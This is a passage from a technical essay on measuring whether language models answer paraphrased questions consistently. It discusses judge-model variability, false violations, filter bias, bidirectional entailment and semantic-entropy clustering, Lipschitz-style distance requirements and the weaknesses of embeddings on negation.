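Judge models can add inconsistency of their own when their instructions are reworded. When Subasic and colleagues had judges rate the correctness of answers from 1 to 5, agreement across five wordings of the instructions averaged a kappa of 0.47. GPT-oss-120B reached 0.85, but Qwen3-VL reached only 0.20. People who followed reworded instructions reached 0.80 across the study's tasks. Part of the judges' inconsistency may be justified, since the raters didn't consider the instructions fully equivalent, but that doesn't easily explain the gap between judges and people.

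A tester should therefore keep the judge's instructions fixed throughout a test. Even then, the choice of judge can matter. Hua and colleagues graded the ARC-Challenge answers with two judges and got almost the same average accuracies from both. But for Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, the standard deviation across templates was 0.020 when Gemini judged them and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini did. Since the answers were the same, the judge caused most of the extra variation.

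Comparing two outputs without a correct answer to refer to is even harder. Cho and colleagues used sentence embeddings for free-text answers and counted two answers as the same if their similarity was above 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false violations occurred because the embeddings of different ways of saying that the answer was unknown weren't similar enough.

Another kind of false violation came from questions with several right answers. Asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, a model might answer "son" to one wording and "successor" to another. Cho and colleagues count this as a false violation because both answers are correct. Under the formula for paraphrase invariance, whether this is a violation depends on how the tester defines ≈. It is a violation if ≈ requires the same answer, but not if ≈ only requires that both answers be acceptable. The second definition requires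 the tester to know which answers are acceptable, and metamorphic testing was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### Correcting the count

If a tester knows what share of reported violations are real, the basic correction is to multiply the reported failure rate by that share. At the 17% failure rate for paraphrasing, 1,000 pairs would produce 170 reported violations. If 62% of these are real, about 105 violations remain and 65 are false, so the corrected rate is 10.5%.

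These numbers are only illustrative, because the 62% isn't specific to paraphrasing. Cho and colleagues sampled equally from all combinations, so a relation that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed often. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a later paper on their testing tool, reports that between 0% and 70% of violations were false, depending on the relation and task. Across that range, anywhere from 51 to all 170 of the reported violations could be real.

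A separate figure for paraphrasing would not be very precise either. With three models, four tasks and three violations from each combination, at most 36 of the checked violations came from the paraphrase relation. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points in either direction.

The multiplication also leaves out the violations that the test missed. Cho and colleagues chose their similarity cutoffs to retain 75% of the real violations in some preliminary data, so the comparison missed the other quarter. If it missed a quarter here too, the 105 real violations would be three quarters of a true total of 140. The corrected rate would then be 14%, much closer to the original 17%. That wouldn't be a reason to trust the original figure, because the closeness would come from false positives and missed violations partly canceling out.

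A tester can read the violations instead of borrowing these numbers. Reading 170 pairs takes perhaps a day, far less than checking all 1,000 rewordings. Reading a random sample of the pairs that passed would also give some idea of how many violations the comparison missed. A more careful tester would also remove faulty pairs from the total, since they shouldn't have been in the test, though this usually changes the rate only slightly.

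### When the filter makes the test too easy

Strict filters reduce false violations, but they also tend to keep rewordings that hardly change anything, since those are the most likely to pass a check on meaning.

In the audit by Singh and colleagues, the paraphraser returned eight of 50 school mathematics questions unchanged, character for character. A model that always takes the most probable next word will almost certainly give the same answer to identical questions, so these eight were consistent by construction. On the other 42 questions, one of the tested models changed its answer for 21% of the rewordings. Including the eight copies lowers this to 18%. The paraphraser also produced the same rewording twice for 69% of the questions in the audit, so two rewordings per question often provided no more evidence than one.

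Researchers can easily exclude copies, as Faghih and colleagues did by limiting how many words a rewording could share with the original. A bigger problem is that filters can also remove difficult rewordings. "Can I have alcohol with ibuprofen?" would pass almost any filter as a rewording of "Can I take ibuprofen with alcohol?" Someone might instead type "had two glasses of wine, is nurofen a bad idea," which a strict filter would probably reject because it adds details. But people really ask questions like this, and a model may be more likely to answer them badly.

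The filter could change the measured rate substantially. Suppose half of all valid rewordings are light edits, which make a model change its answer 2% of the time, and half are thorough rewrites, which make it change its answer 12% of the time. The true rate is 7%. If the filter keeps 95% of the light edits and 40% of the thorough rewrites, the measured rate is about 5%, even though every rewording in the test is valid.

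The bias may be worse when the filter and the tested model are similar. A rewording that causes an error in the tested model may also cause one in the filter, which then removes the pair that would have revealed the problem. Direct evidence on how often this happens is scarce. In the metamorphic study, Hermes 2 wrote the paraphrases and still had the highest failure rate, at 21%, though this may be only because it was the weakest of the three models.

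It is also uncertain how much harder thorough rewrites are. Subasic and colleagues found no clear relation between how similar two sets of judging instructions were and how well the resulting judgments agreed (a correlation of −0.11). However, nearly all of their pairs had embedding similarities between 0.92 and 0.95, so a relation would be hard to detect.

Running the same test with a lenient filter and a strict one shows how much the filter changes the violation rate, but not which rate is more accurate. If the rate falls under the strict filter, the filter may have removed faulty rewordings, difficult valid ones, or both. Finding out requires reading the rejected pairs, and the audits described here covered only rewordings that testers had accepted or used.

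## Can an entailment model decide which wordings are equivalent?

Some filters in these tests, such as the one Faghih and colleagues used, relied on an entailment model to check that a rewording and the original question each followed from the other. This check, called bidirectional entailment, is probably the closest thing testers have to a formal definition of "means the same."

### From logic to a cutoff

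In logic, one statement entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. Two statements that entail each other are therefore true in exactly the same situations. Mutual entailment is an equivalence relation, so if entailment models detected it perfectly, testers could use it as P, at least for statements.

Computational linguists use a looser notion. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, say that one text entails another if a person who read and trusted the first would most likely conclude that the second is true. They add that paraphrasing can be seen as entailment in both directions. Entailment models estimate this kind of entailment, and testers turn the estimate into a verdict with a cutoff. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic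 Semantic Information Gain Reward*, count two answers x and y as equivalent if

E(x, y) > τ and E(y, x) > τ

where E(x, y) is the model's probability that x entails y, given the question, and τ is the cutoff.

This relation need not be transitive, even if the probabilities are perfect. Imagine 120 equally likely situations. Statement A is true in situations 1 to 100, B in 11 to 110, and C in 21 to 120. A and B overlap in 90 situations, so each has probability 0.9 given the other. The same is true of B and C. But A and C overlap in only 80 situations, so each has probability 0.8 given the other. With a cutoff of 0.85, A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C.

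In general, if both links just reach the cutoff τ, the probability of C given A can be as low as 2τ − 1. At Faghih and colleagues' cutoff of 0.75, that is 0.5. Raising the cutoff reduces the problem, but only a cutoff of 1 removes it, and few natural rewordings would pass that.

The looser notion also allows inferences that depend on general knowledge. A reader who knows some biology would infer from "The newt has a heart" that it has a kidney, and vice versa. Quine's pair could therefore count as equivalent even at a high cutoff, although the two phrases differ in meaning.

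### Sorting answers by meaning

Bidirectional entailment became popular as a way to compare answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, wanted to measure a language model's uncertainty. In one of their examples, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The first two answers mean the same thing, so their shared meaning has probability 0.9, although neither wording has more than 0.5.

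Their measure, semantic entropy, is −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the total probability of all answers with meaning c. It is zero when every answer means the same thing. Counting the two Paris answers as one lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues later used this kind of entropy to detect wrong answers that a model makes up arbitrarily (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024).

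The grouping algorithm works like this:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with one member of each existing group, placing the question before both answers. ("Paris" alone isn't a statement, so it can't entail anything.)
4. If the entailment model finds entailment in both directions, add the answer to that group. If no group matches, start a new one.
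5. Continue until every answer has a group, then add up the probabilities in each group.

A tester could use the same groups to define ≈, the rule for when two outputs count as the same. Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of a group because they assume that sameness of meaning is transitive. This saves many comparisons, but it makes the groups unreliable when the model's judgments aren't transitive.

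### When A matches B and B matches C

Suppose a model gives three answers when asked how long to wait before drinking after taking ibuprofen:

- A: "Wait ten hours."
- B: "Wait overnight."
- C: "Wait until tomorrow."

An entailment model could reasonably match A with B, since a night lasts about ten hours, and B with C. It shouldn't match A with C, because someone who took the pill at eight in the morning could drink at six that evening under A but not under C. The algorithm's result then depends on the order of the answers:

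| Order of the answers | Groups |
| --- | --- |
| A first | {A, B} and {C} |
| B first | {A, B, C} |
| C first | {B, C} and {A} |

If the three answers are equally probable, the semantic entropy is 0 when B comes first and 0.64 otherwise, so the order of the same answers can change whether the model looks certain or unsure.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, use this greedy method to look for models whose answers on sensitive topics are unusually uniform. They explicitly treat GPT-4o-mini's entailment judgments as transitive. Their written instructions keep an answer in the first group it joins, while their pseudocode can move it to a later group. If the judgments are transitive, both versions produce the same groups. But if B matches both A and C, A and C don't match each other, and the answers arrive in the order A, C, B, the instructions put B with A and the pseudocode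 puts B with C.

Other researchers link every matching pair and treat everything joined by a chain of links as one group, called a connected component. The order no longer matters, but A and C always end up in the same group, as in the chain of ibuprofen questions. Hu and colleagues group answers this way when they train a model to search for information, rewarding it when a search makes the correct group more probable. If the correct answer were "ten hours," their method could also reward a search that makes "until tomorrow" more probable.

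*SePer* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a group as a set of answers that all match one another. This keeps A and C apart but doesn't determine whether B belongs with A or C.

The choice of rule may matter little in practice. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) adapted the search for unusually uniform answers to models that take images as input, and tried both connected components and a stricter rule. The stricter rule flagged 138 cases instead of 142 and kept nine of the ten most suspicious. However, the prompt tells the entailment judge to ignore differences in detail and check only whether one answer's core claim covers the other's. Checking both directions is largely meant to detect when one text is more detailed than the other, so both rules started from a fairly loose relation.

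### How well do the groups match human ones?

For short factual answers, entailment models agree with people most of the time. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their method was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Dai and colleagues compared an entailment model with people who had judged whether generated answers matched a reference answer. The model's accuracy ranged from 87.0% to 97.2%, depending on the questions and the system that answered them. The human judges' accuracy ranged from 95.5% to 100%.

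Liao and colleagues tested three language models as entailment judges on 200 pairs of answers and found accuracies of 88% to 92%. Their audit flagged a similar number of cases with each judge, between 138 and 145, but not always the same cases. For the two judges that agreed least, about 20 of the roughly 140 cases flagged with each judge were not flagged with the other.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared whole groupings instead of single pairs. They had GPT-4-turbo generate questions with several right answers, giving it "Name a continent on Earth" as an example. After removing duplicates and unsuitable questions, they had 131 left, and they collected 100 answers to each from GPT-4o-mini. One person then sorted the answers by meaning. They used three measures, each of which equals 1 for identical groupings:

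- Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs that both groupings treat alike, either by putting the two answers together or by keeping them apart.
- The Fowlkes–Mallows index looks only at pairs that at least one grouping puts together. It takes the share of the method's pairs that the person also put together, and the share of the person's pairs that the method also put together, and multiplies the two and takes the square root.
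- Normalized mutual information measures how much an answer's group in one grouping reveals about its group in the other. It is 0 if it reveals nothing.

These are the results for questions where the person found more than one meaning:

| Entailment judge | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Small entailment model | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

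So the method and the person disagreed on about one pair in six, even though telling Africa from Asia is easier than comparing two pieces of medical advice. On questions where the person thought every answer meant the same, GPT-4o-mini still put 20% of pairs in different groups, and the entailment model did so for 11%. Only one person annotated the answers, so some of these differences may be that person's mistakes.

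Small differences in presentation can cause such splits. In an example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), two accurate descriptions of heating ice fail the two-way test because they present the information in different orders.

### Treating mistakes as noise

Wrong links can do more damage than missing ones. Suppose there are 20 answers, ten with one meaning and ten with another. A wrong link between any of the 100 pairs that cross the two groups merges them into one connected component. If the judge wrongly links each such pair with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance of a merger is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

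*A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) proposes a method that tolerates stray links. It treats the judge's verdicts as a random graph, in which two texts are linked with probability p if they mean the same thing and q if they don't. Spectral clustering then searches for groups with many links inside them and few between them. In the example above, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.01, each answer has about eight links to its own side and usually none to the other, so one wrong link has little effect on the grouping.

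Liu proves that, under certain conditions, the resulting entropy approaches the true value as the number of texts grows. The tester has to supply the number of groups or estimate it from the data.

The proof assumes that a true grouping exists and that the judge's mistakes are random departures from it. This is reasonable for a judge that makes occasional mistakes, but it fits "ten hours" and "overnight" less well, because a judge that links them once will probably link them nearly every time. Taking more samples would then make the two meanings look more like one.

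### Questions aren't true or false

A paraphrase test has to compare questions as well as answers, and the usual definition of entailment doesn't cover questions, because a question such as "Is it safe to drink after taking ibuprofen?" is neither true nor false. An entailment model will still score a pair of questions, but it is unclear what the score measures. The score does seem informative, since people largely agreed with the filters in Faghih and colleagues' study, although those filters also included a language model's judgment.

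In the 1980s, the logicians Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof defined entailment for questions. On their account, a question divides the possible situations into classes, one for each complete answer. One question entails another if every complete answer to the first settles the second. "How many hours should I wait?" entails "Should I wait more than eight hours?" but not the reverse. Two questions that entail each other divide the situations in the same way, so mutual entailment is again an equivalence relation.

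The ibuprofen pair shows how much depends on the reading. A casual reader takes both questions to ask whether the two drugs mix safely, so any complete answer to one settles the other. A stricter reader might take "Can I take ibuprofen with alcohol?" to ask whether both orders are safe:

| Drinking after the pill | Pill after drinking | "Can I take ibuprofen with alcohol?" | "Is it safe to drink after taking ibuprofen?" |
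| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safe | safe | yes | yes |
| safe | unsafe | no | yes |
| unsafe | safe | no | no |
| unsafe | unsafe | no | no |

On this reading, neither question entails the other. A "no" to the first doesn't settle the second, and a "yes" to the second doesn't settle the first, because the danger may lie only in taking the pill after drinking. If the first question instead asks about each order separately, it has four complete answers and entails the second, but the second still doesn't entail the first.

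The definition therefore makes the disagreement between the readers precise, but it doesn't determine which reading is right. Under this definition, "Is it safe?" and "Is it unsafe?" are also equivalent, since an answer to either settles the other. The correct reply to one is "yes" when the correct reply to the other is "no", so a tester who adopts the definition has to compare what the replies imply instead of matching the words.

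### Entailment models are sensitive to wording too

In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) tested whether rewording the texts changes entailment models' predictions. They had a paraphraser reword sentences from a standard set of entailment problems, discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original, and asked crowdworkers to check the rest for grammar and similarity of meaning. The resulting test set, PaRTE, has 1,126 pairs of original and reworded problems.

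RoBERTa, the most accurate model, changed its verdict on 8.0% of the problems. The figure was 9.5% for BERT, 10.1% for GPT-3, and 15% to 17% for two simpler models. RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.6%, because changes from wrong to right offset most of the changes from right to wrong. Its verdict changed more often on problems it had originally got wrong (20.9%) than on those it had got right (5.5%).

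The crowdworkers' check was also imperfect. Verma and colleagues found and removed 52 further problems (4%) in which the rewording had changed the correct verdict. These rewordings weren't strictly equivalent, because replacing a text with one that it entails and that entails it can't change what follows from it. Even the example that introduces the data changes a cost that "is expected to top" $150 million into one that "will top" it.

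These models are old, but later judges have a related weakness. In Kaliutau's experiment, rewording the rest of a passage made four language models much more likely to overlook a planted change in meaning. PaRTE instead used rewordings that should not change the verdict. Both errors matter to a tester, because a verdict that wrongly changes can remove valid rewordings from a test, and an overlooked change in meaning can let faulty ones in.

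### Is the test circular?

One objection to using an entailment model is that it is itself sensitive to wording, and the tester is using it to find out whether another model is. This invalidates the test if the judging model's mistakes guarantee the result. For example, if a tester counted two questions as paraphrases whenever the tested model gave them equivalent answers, every model would pass, including one that answers at random.

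Using the model under test to judge equivalence can hide failures, because it may reject as not equivalent the same unusual wordings that it answers differently.

This can happen even when the judge is fairly accurate. Suppose the tested model changes its answer on 100 of 1,000 valid rewordings. One judge wrongly rejects 100 rewordings at random, including about ten of the failures. That leaves about 90 failures among 900 rewordings, so the measured rate is still about 10%. A second judge also wrongly rejects 100, but 50 of them are failures, because it errs on many of the same wordings as the tested model. The measured rate falls to 5.6%. Both judges accept 90% of valid rewordings, so their accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

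Faghih and colleagues' study has some of this overlap, since GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, helped filter them and was one of the tested models. GPT-4.1-mini had a slightly lower mismatch rate on GSM8K than the larger GPT-4.1, as one would expect if the overlap had helped it, but the difference is much too small to show that it did.

A judge from a different model family helps if it makes different mistakes, but a tester can't assume it will, because models often learn from similar text. Adding more judges has the same limitation. If every judge must accept a rewording, adding judges can even make the problem worse, because a difficult wording has more chances to be rejected.

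Circularity is less of a problem for reported violations than for low violation rates. A violation is a specific pair of questions, and if people agree that the two ask the same thing, it doesn't matter how the tester found them. A low rate is harder to check because the missed failures are among the pairs the judge rejected.

The tester can look for them by also running the model on the rejected pairs and asking people which of those pairs are valid. In the example with the second judge, the model would change its answer on about 20 of every 40 valid pairs that the judge rejected and about two of every 40 that it accepted. People also disagree about paraphrases, but their judgments don't depend on which wordings are difficult for the tested model, so even a small sample should be enough to detect a gap that large.

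## Can distances between sentence embeddings replace a yes-or-no relation?

An entailment model produces a score between 0 and 1, and a cutoff throws most of that information away. A tester could instead keep the grading and let the answers differ more as the questions do:

for all x and y in D: T(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L × d(x, y)

The Lipschitz condition T ≤ L · d(x, y) can be applied without deciding whether x is a paraphrase of y. Here d(x, y) is the distance between the two texts, T is the distance between the model's outputs on them, and L is a fixed number that limits how fast the output may change. Very close wordings must get very similar answers, but the answers may differ by any amount once the wordings are far enough apart.

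### A requirement from fairness research

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses this condition to define fair treatment. A classifier should treat two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. It gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, such as which credit cards a company's website shows them based on tracking data. Two people's distributions may differ by no more than the distance between the people, which amounts to building L into d. A classifier that treats everyone alike always meets this condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful classifier that meets it.

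Dwork and colleagues assume that someone supplies the distances, and call justifying this assumption one of the hardest parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose a metric or a civil rights organization might propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the question of what it means for two people to be similar. A tester who applies the condition to language models must answer the same question about wordings, unless sentence embeddings can answer it.

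### Measuring the two distances

For outputs, one of the measures that Dwork and colleagues use is total variation:

T(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of answer a under the two wordings. T is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If a model says "yes" with probability 0.8 to one wording and 0.6 to another, and otherwise "no," T is 0.2. With free text, the tester still has to group answers by meaning before adding up their probabilities. The graded requirement therefore does away with P but not with ≈.

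Testers usually compare two input embeddings, pictured as arrows, by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a measure that resembles a distance but breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. By this measure, two arrows at right angles are 1 apart, but ten steps of 9 degrees between them add up to only about 0.12. Since the requirement applies to every step, the outputs at the two ends could differ by at most about 0.12 × L. As the steps get smaller, this limit shrinks toward zero, and the model would again have to give the same output everywhere.

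The angle between two embeddings obeys the triangle inequality, and dividing it by 180 degrees gives a distance d between 0 and 1. Two texts with the same embedding are at distance 0, so they must get identical outputs whether or not they mean the same thing.

### What happens to the chain

With this distance, a chain of small rewordings no longer forces the two ends to get the same answer. Suppose the six ibuprofen questions lie evenly along an arc, each 0.1 from the next, so that the first and last are 0.5 apart. With L = 2, the outputs on neighboring questions may differ by 0.2, and the outputs on the first and last may differ completely. A model could give these answers:

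| Question | "10 hours" | "24 hours" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |

This model satisfies the requirement on every pair and answers the first and last questions correctly, which no model could do under the yes-or-no specification. However, people who ask one of the middle questions get a partly random answer about a medicine.

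A deterministic model can't avoid the problem this way. Its outputs on two questions are either identical (T = 0) or different (T = 1), so the requirement becomes that it must give equal outputs whenever d(x, y) < 1/L. This is a cutoff, so the chain argument applies again to any chain whose steps are all shorter than 1/L.

### Why no value of L works

Questions 1 and 6 in the ibuprofen example use nearly the same words, so an embedding model might well put them only 0.05 apart, rather than half the maximum distance as the example assumed. Suppose the model also puts "Is it safe to drink after taking ibuprofen?" 0.3 away from a valid but much more casual rewording.

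A model that answers questions 1 and 6 correctly has T = 1 on that pair, so L must be at least 1/0.05 = 20. With L = 20, the upper limit on T for the paraphrases is 20 × 0.3 = 6. T can never exceed 1, so the model meets the requirement even if it answers "yes" to one paraphrase and "no" to the other. The requirement doesn't restrict any pair that is at least 0.05 apart.

The numbers don't matter, only their order. Let x and y be texts with different right answers, let u and v be paraphrases, and suppose d(x, y) ≤ d(u, v). There are two cases:

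- If L × d(x, y) < 1, no model that satisfies the requirement can always answer both x and y correctly.
- If L × d(x, y) ≥ 1, then L × d(u, v) ≥ 1 as well, so the requirement allows any change between u and v.

So no value of L both allows correct answers on the first pair and restricts the answers on the second. A curved limit wouldn't help, because the same proof works for any limit on change that never decreases as distance grows.

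Tolerating some errors helps little. If a model gives the right answer to x and to y with probability p each, its outputs on them differ by at least 2p − 1. In the example, L must be at least 20 × (2p − 1), which allows a change of 6 × (2p − 1) on the paraphrases. That is less than 1 only if p is below about 58%, so the tester would have to accept a model that does little better than chance on the ibuprofen questions.

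The two pairs don't have to concern the same subject, so a single close pair about ibuprofen can make the requirement useless for more distant paraphrases about tax law. A tester could avoid this by choosing a separate L for each question, but that also fails if a text is closer to another with a different right answer than to its own paraphrase.

### Where embedding models put a negation

This happens often with negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity." People rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent to it (0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1). Yet eight of nine embedding models placed the original closer to its own negation, and the ninth had a tie. Converting some of Cao's cosines to angles shows what this does to L, if the task is to say whether each sentence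 is true:

| Embedding model | Distance to paraphrase | Distance to negation | Smallest L for opposite answers | L × distance to paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 9.0 | 1.75 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 11.1 | 1.33 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 8.3 | 1.26 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9.9 | 1.00 |

Every figure in the last column is at least 1, so none of these models supplies a distance that restricts the paraphrase.

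A strict reader might object that a "study" isn't the same as "DNA," but Cao ran the same comparison on a collection of sentence pairs. Among those that people had rated between 0.8 and 1, the negation was closer in about 23% of cases on average across eight models, ranging from about 16% for the best model to about 27% for the worst. Some of these pairs differ in small details, so the rate for strict paraphrases may be lower.

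Cao's explanation is that the models give more weight to topic than to negation, which suits a search engine. Someone looking up whether polar bear DNA helps fight obesity probably also wants to see articles that deny it.

A harder test in the same study adds antonyms. Negating a sentence and replacing a word with its opposite, such as changing "good" to "not bad," roughly preserves the meaning, although it changes more words than either edit alone. The embedding models had to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates. The same eight models averaged 59% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The best of three larger models built on language models reached 82%, but the other two did no better than the smaller ones.

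Negation may no longer be the worst problem. Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, made small changes to English texts and compared the embeddings of both versions with that of a translation of the original. For example, a translation of "The doctor believes the treatment works" should be closer to that sentence than to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works." They tested 14 models on more than 275 languages, and none was perfect. All four kinds of change caused errors, but negation caused fewer than antonyms, more general words ("bird" for "penguin") or swaps of who did what to whom.

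The averages in that study probably overstate the errors for English, because they include many languages that are rare online, where embedding models do worse. Replacing a word with a more general one also doesn't always change the right answer. Length is a bigger worry for a tester, since accuracy was about 15% to 16% lower on paragraphs with one edited sentence than on single sentences. People often give a language model several sentences of background before asking a question, and one "not" has less effect on the embedding of a long message.

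Embedding models can also miss differences between numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally captured numerical details poorly. It gives the example of a company's market share growing by 2% rather than 20%. Embeddings could similarly fail to separate two questions that differ only in the dose of a medicine.

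The proof requires only one close pair with different answers and one distant pair of paraphrases. There is also evidence that harmless rewording affects embedding models. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) reworded the texts in 19 English test sets and measured how well three embedding models did their usual tasks. The average score fell from 70.5 to 66.5 or 68.1, depending on which language model wrote the paraphrases. Faulty paraphrases may account for part of the fall. One of the three embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is much larger than any model Michail and colleagues tested.

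### Drawing a box around each sentence

If no single distance works everywhere, a tester could give each sentence a neighborhood with its own shape. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, did this for two small classifiers. One recognizes when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognizes medical questions. A chatbot could use such a classifier as a filter, for example to avoid giving medical advice. Their method works like this:

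1. Take a sentence from the training data, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
2. Produce variants of it by adding typing errors, repeating or reordering words, or asking a language model to reword it.
3. Compute the embedding of the sentence and of each variant.
4. Record the lowest and highest value of each number in these embeddings. The ranges form a box with as many dimensions as the embedding has numbers. (Rotating the axes first makes the box tighter.)
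5. Use a verification program to try to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

A successful proof covers infinitely many points, whereas a test covers only the wordings someone tried. But a proof is useful only if new rewordings land inside the box. The results for the medical classifier, before any special training, show how these two aims conflict:

| Neighborhood of each sentence | Neighborhoods proved | New variants inside a neighborhood |
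| --- | --- | --- |
| Small cube | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Cube ten times as wide | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around reworded versions | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The small cubes are easy to verify because they contain almost nothing except the original sentences. The boxes have about 200 times the average volume of the larger cubes, but the program could verify ten times as many of them, apparently because their shape fits the data better. Special training and a stronger verification program raised the verified share to 88%.

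An earlier attempt at this method verified much less. In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) couldn't verify any box in the full 384-dimensional embedding space. The largest cubes they could verify extended 0.001 from a sentence, while the closest sentences in their data were 0.05 apart. After reducing the embeddings to 30 dimensions, they verified two boxes, which held six and three versions of practically the same sentence with different typing errors.

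The later study also reports that the verified medical boxes contain 70.6% of 15,530 variants, but the 28.7% figure is a better guide. The 15,530 variants appear to be the ones used to build the boxes, and a box contains its own variants by construction. Since the program verified 73.5% of the boxes, we would expect a figure near 70% even if no new wording ever fell inside a box.

### What the proof is about

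Verifying a box proves something about the vectors in it, which is useful only if those vectors represent the right sentences. Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between vectors and sentences the embedding gap. Most points in a box aren't the embedding of any text, an objection that the computer scientists Emanuele La Malfa and Marta Kwiatkowska have also raised. These extra points make the proof harder than necessary but don't invalidate it. A sentence in the box that belongs to a different class is a worse problem, because the proof then guarantees that the classifier mislabels it.

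Faulty rewordings can cause this, since each one stretches the box. Two annotators checked 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For rewordings by Vicuna, a language model from 2023, they judged the label still correct for 78% and 70% of the chatbot questions and for 88% and 74% of the medical ones. They agreed only weakly about which rewordings had kept their label (an intraclass correlation of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, both thought the meaning was similar but the label had changed. The original asked whether having feelings would "make you a computer or an actual human," and the rewording replaced "you" with "it," so the user was no longer asking about the chatbot.

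Casadio and colleagues then looked for boxes that contained a sentence of the wrong class. They found at most 3 in 3,400 for the chatbot questions and none for the medical ones, and concluded that the problem doesn't seem severe in practice.

That result is encouraging for these filters, but it is weak evidence about a model that answers questions. The filters sort questions by subject, which embeddings capture well. One of the variants in the study adds a negation, turning the example above into "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" The negation is harmless for the filter because the user is still asking about the chatbot's identity. Similarly, all six ibuprofen questions are medical, so one box around them would contain no error for the filter. But for a model that has to say how many hours to wait, the same box would contain questions with two different right answers. The study also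 searched only other sentences from the datasets and their variants, and did not deliberately look for small edits that change the class.

### Learning a better distance

The proof rules out only distances that put some pair with different answers closer together than some pair of paraphrases. A better distance could avoid this, and the embeddings may already contain the necessary information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that match images with captions and found that adding "not" to a phrase shifts its embedding in a fairly consistent direction, although the usual similarity score reflects this shift poorly.

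Cao tried to recover this information by giving more weight to the numbers in an embedding that best separate negations from paraphrases. Average accuracy rose from 77% to 82% on the simple negation test, and 200 training examples raised it from 59% to 74% on the harder test with antonyms. The gains are useful, but on the simpler test about one paraphrase in five was still farther from the original sentence than the negation was. Cao applies the new weights only to tasks where negation matters, so a tester has to know in advance which differences are important.

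A second approach is to retrain the embedding model. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) does this with groups of three sentences, written by a language model, that cover negation and hedges such as "may." Either way, whoever supplies the training examples must first decide which sentences should be close together.

### Asking people for the distances

Dwork and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts how far apart two people are. A tester could do the same with questions, but 1,000 questions form 499,500 pairs, which is a lot for experts to judge. The triangle inequality can narrow the range of a missing distance without determining it. For example, if two questions are each 0.1 from a third, the distance between them can be anything from 0 to 0.2.

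*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) therefore asks experts to score only a small sample of pairs. It notes that no method can guarantee the full condition from a sample, and aims for a weaker one. For paraphrases, most of the wordings that users type would be outside the sample.

Even with a complete set of distances, the tester would still have to decide which sentences are paraphrases. Suppose some distance d and number L work as intended, so that L × d is at least 1 for every pair with different right answers and below 1 for every pair of paraphrases. Then the rule "d is less than 1/L" separates the two kinds of pair. Anyone who could build such a distance could already say which of these pairs are paraphrases. The distance does add a way to handle cases in between, such as a change from "often" to "usually."

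People who disagree about whether two questions are paraphrases may also assign them different distances. The casual reader might put the two original ibuprofen questions at distance 0 and the pharmacist might put them at 0.5. With L = 2, the first distance requires identical answers and the second allows any answers. The average distance, 0.25, allows the outputs to differ by up to 0.5, which is too loose for the casual reader and too strict for the pharmacist. Dwork and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different users. A tester could at least report the results separately for each reader's distances.

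## Can translation serve as the equivalence relation?

Translators already do much of what a tester wants from a paraphrase relation, since their job is to produce different texts with the same meaning. A tester could therefore ask a model the same question in several languages and require the same answer in each:

for all questions q and languages l and m: f(q_l) ≈ f(q_m)

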